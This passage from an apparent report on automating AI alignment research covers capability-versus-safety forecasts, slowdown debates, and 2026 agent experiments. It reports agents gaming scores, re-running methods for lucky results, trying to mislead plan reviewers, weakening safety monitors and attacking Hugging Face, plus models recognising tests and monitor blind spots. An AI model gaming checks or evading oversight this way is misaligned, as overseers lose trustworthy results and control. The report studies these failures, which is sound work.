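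Supporters of automation can reply that human researchers in a hurry would face the same problems with less evidence. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains hidden errors. They support their comparison of human and automated research with arguments and examples, but they don't measure how many errors survive review in each. The experiment with hidden errors could begin to measure this. Until then, their argument is a stronger reason to keep people responsible for the final assessment than to stop AI from producing the studies.

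### Capability research may speed up first

Automated alignment research could be sound and still arrive too late if AI speeds up capability research first.

One forecaster tried to estimate which areas of research AI would first make ten times as fast. The forecast compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capability research on seven factors:

- how long the tasks take;
- how much the work depends on new insight;
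- how much training data exists;
- how good the feedback is;
- whether progress is limited by labour or by computing power;
- how much a scheming AI could interfere;
- how strongly companies want to automate the work.

The forecaster combined their own ratings with ratings from three AI systems, then weighted the factors by importance. Higher scores mean AI should speed up the area more easily.

| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
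|---|---:|---|---:|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and running models efficiently | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation and selection | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

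The gap between safety and capabilities depends heavily on the feedback factor. Without it, the same ratings and weights give averages of about 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. Safety research's one large advantage is that it depends more on labour and less on computing power, so additional AI researchers should help it more. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and was unsure of both the ratings and the weights, so the order of the areas is more informative than the exact scores.

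Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, also expects capability research to speed up more than alignment research. An AI cannot fake high performance on a coding benchmark, so developers can train it directly on the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Qualities such as honesty are harder to define, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of cases, but its internal activity showed signs that it recognised the test in 29%.

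Faster safety research would also give people more to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could get through roughly a hundred million words a day. They could judge the main results without reading everything, but they would depend heavily on AI-written summaries. Those summaries would have to come from a reliable AI, and building one is a goal of alignment research.

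A reader of the ten-area forecast replied that capability researchers may lose some of their advantage. Once AI can do tasks that take a week, a simple test of whether a new version is better may also take a long time. Safety researchers could never use the most direct test, giving an AI enough power to take over and seeing whether it does, so they already rely on quicker proxies. This might help them work faster, but they still have to decide what the proxies show.

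The reader's point has some support. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. For now, though, agents still do much better at work that is easy to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. Pachocki likewise writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

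Companies can influence which research speeds up first. The forecaster suggests that they could use each new model only for safety research for its first month, or reserve a fixed share of their computing power for that work. A company would find either commitment hard to keep if it expected competitors to use the time to get ahead. Researchers could also find ways to measure more safety problems, although Cotton-Barratt's warning about training models to satisfy poor measures applies here.

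### Taking the race for granted

Critics can object to Hobbhahn's assumption that nobody will stop racing, because slowing the race might do more for safety than any research done during it. A promise that AI will solve alignment in time could also make governments less willing to step in.

In a comment on *What's the short timeline plan?*, a reader named Akash outlined an alternative that assumes technical work will not be enough and relies mainly on the US government. Its supporters would demonstrate AI systems' dangerous abilities to officials and train people to explain misalignment to senior policymakers. They would also plan what the other companies should do if one gained an insurmountable lead, help governments prepare for emergencies, draft proposals for a joint international project, and develop ways to verify that companies and countries follow new rules.

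One reply is that a government is unlikely to act within two or three years. Akash thought this was very uncertain, because incidents or convincing demonstrations could quickly change officials' minds. The United States had passed the Patriot Act soon after the September 11 attacks. Another reader thought that a sudden rise in concern could make a treaty between the United States and China possible within a year, or even weeks.

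Hobbhahn made his assumption because he was planning for the worst case. He argued that *if* companies are going to race, they should use their first AGI for alignment, control and security. He also thought developers could use a human-level AI for things other than building a more powerful successor. He welcomed Akash's suggestion and encouraged someone to write a full plan centred on government action. The two plans can coexist, and the case for automated research does not depend on rejecting a slowdown.

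The assumption now looks somewhat too pessimistic. Cotra notes that after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntarily slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra thinks a lasting reduction in risk will probably require technical standards shared across the industry and across countries.

Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, with people remaining part of the process. He also wants developers to coordinate slowdowns when they need time to become confident in their safety measures. OpenAI is pursuing self-improving AI because he believes this is the only way it can stay at the frontier, but he does not think greatly accelerating this research is right for the field as a whole. He thinks the strongest reason to continue quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned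 AI to defend against other AI, especially in computer security.

People can still choose to slow down. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Automated research could make a slowdown more useful, because people working with AI systems would get much more safety research done in a month of delay than they could alone. The delay would also give people time to work out what the results mean, which Bowkis and colleagues find the hardest part to automate safely.

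Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Cotra warns that researchers do not yet know enough about the current risk, or about how well companies' precautions work, to begin writing such standards.

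## What AI systems had achieved in alignment research by late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had given AI agents real alignment problems to work on. The results bear on whether agents do well on gradeable problems, which a program can score automatically, as supporters of automation expect. They also bear on two things critics doubt: that the agents will work honestly, and that success on these problems will carry over to open-ended research.

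### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of agents had outperformed people on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the harder problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves, with the weak model in the place of the people. Researchers know the correct answers but withhold them from the agents, so they can measure how much of the strong model's ability a training method brings out. They call this measure the performance gap recovered:

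performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's answers. The ceiling is the score the same model reaches after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, or 0.25 of it. A student that gets 79% right has recovered 0.95.

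The models in this experiment had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or only about $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents spent about seven times as many hours on the problem.

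One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example. It compares the teacher's answer with the one the strong model leans towards, adjusts the doubtful answers, trains the strong model on the result, and repeats the process with the improved model. Wen and colleagues could follow such methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. That supports Leike's claim that good research is easier to recognise than to produce, at least when people have a score to help them.

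The 0.97 score is probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. This method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

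Wen and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that had scored 0.78, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. Performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. The team suspects that its way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, and it tested only one idea, so better results may still be possible at that scale. But the agents have so far succeeded only on small models, and Anthropic says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

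### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues moved on to ten kinds of misbehaviour that developers already test for. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking, and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

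The scoring resembles the performance gap recovered, except that the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 20% on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of about 50%, and it would score zero if it made no progress on the third.

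According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that uses an AI to hold conversations designed to provoke such behaviour. The Petri results are the best evidence of real improvement because nobody used them to choose the methods.

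The improvements depended on the benchmarks people chose, and when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise. Cotton-Barratt's concern about giving automated researchers better things to measure therefore applies even to well-understood failures.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact,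 a problem that a second attempt might have fixed.

On deception, the agents' lead over human researchers depends on whether one compares average results or best methods. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so they could be worth using for the search even if their individual ideas were worse.

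How much guidance the agents need is less clear. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the agents made much faster progress when each started from a different rough suggestion, because otherwise they soon settled on the same few ideas. Chen and colleagues gave agents specific ideas from humans to start from and saw no benefit, even when five agents each had a different one.

### A weaker model training a stronger one

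Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial of the step that bootstrapping depends on. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

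The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was trying to raise its score on the audit that produced the 65%, while Anthropic trained the released model for many purposes the audit did not cover. The team also did not test whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real successor would go through.

The trial shows that a weaker model can cheaply correct known faults in a stronger one. It gives little evidence about scheming, since a scheming model might behave well whenever it recognised an audit. The team rejected solutions that made the model more likely to notice tests, but this only guards against making the problem worse. Chen and colleagues also note that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. Agents would learn much more slowly from such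 failures than from half-hour training runs.

### Cheating and what supervisors missed

Agents in both studies raised their scores in unintended ways. Wen and colleagues saw them exploit accidental patterns in the data, keep whichever training run happened to score best, and infer hidden answers from changes in the score. On coding problems, agents ran the code to check whether it worked, so they did not need the weak teacher whose supervision they were supposed to improve.

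None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Some methods that exploited patterns in the data passed the team's tests on harder problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the hacks.

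Chen and colleagues took more precautions. One AI monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another later searched the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), about four for each alignment failure. In 26 cases, an agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its group, and the researchers reported none of them as a winner.

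The true rate may be higher, since the 39 cases are only those the monitor caught. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and could have shared their blind spots. It also relied on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

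Another group of alignment researchers found that supervisors can miss agents gaming their score even in a run that looks successful. They studied three projects in which teams of Claude agents competed for the highest score, each producing a couple of hundred submissions. In one, the agents taught a model a set of artificial concepts. The researcher in charge knew the task well and thought all the agents had done valuable work. The group then learned from interviews with copies of the agents, made partway through the run, that one agent had begun optimising directly for a score intended as an independent check. Another had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries to benefit from random variation.

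This gaming did not invalidate the project's overall result, but it suggests that reviewers who believe a run went well may look mainly for evidence that it did. The interviews are an imperfect remedy because an agent could lie.

The same group had much worse results with an open-ended task, in which agents collected evidence for an essay and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the essay had hardly changed. The agents had discovered that the same text could get different scores, so they kept resubmitting it. The researchers told them to try something new, but they soon went back to resubmitting. Their original instruction to maximise the score still applied. The researchers think that asking for evidence for a fixed conclusion may also have encouraged this behaviour.

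In the group's most successful project, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. Their first methods already earned top marks, which made the score useless, so they designed harder tests and used them to find a technique that worked. When the group repeated the project, the agents did much the same. This is a small but encouraging sign that agents can sometimes choose what to measure, which Cotton-Barratt counts as conceptual work.

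Problems have also occurred outside experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can cause this kind of harm without scheming. Developers who use agents to build monitoring systems therefore need to check changes to those systems especially carefully.

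### Open-ended research

Agents did badly on the open-ended essay project both times the group ran it. But it was only one task, and its inconsistent AI judges gave the agents a reason to keep resubmitting the same text.

Chen and colleagues scored their agents on clear metrics and let them choose their own methods, but the agents mostly improved methods that people had already published. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an existing technique.

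In two further runs, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge rated novel enough. The judge rated the winning methods more novel than the human ideas for the same failures. On the Petri audit, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Alignment researchers can already use agents to refine known approaches, but they have much less evidence that agents can find reliable new ones when those approaches run out.

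People will have to review any original research that agents produce, which takes work even in mathematics, where they can check each step. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. Bowkis and colleagues fear shared mistakes of this kind in alignment research, where they would be harder to find.

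OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work, which cover AI research in general, show steady progress on more ordinary tasks. According to a report OpenAI published on November 18, agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement.

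Agents still depend on people for direction. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

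If agents begin to supply more of the ideas, capability research may benefit first. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI's figures for safety are harder to interpret because they measure where researchers put their effort. Work that it classified as safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area it tracked, but OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety, and the aftermath of its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July.
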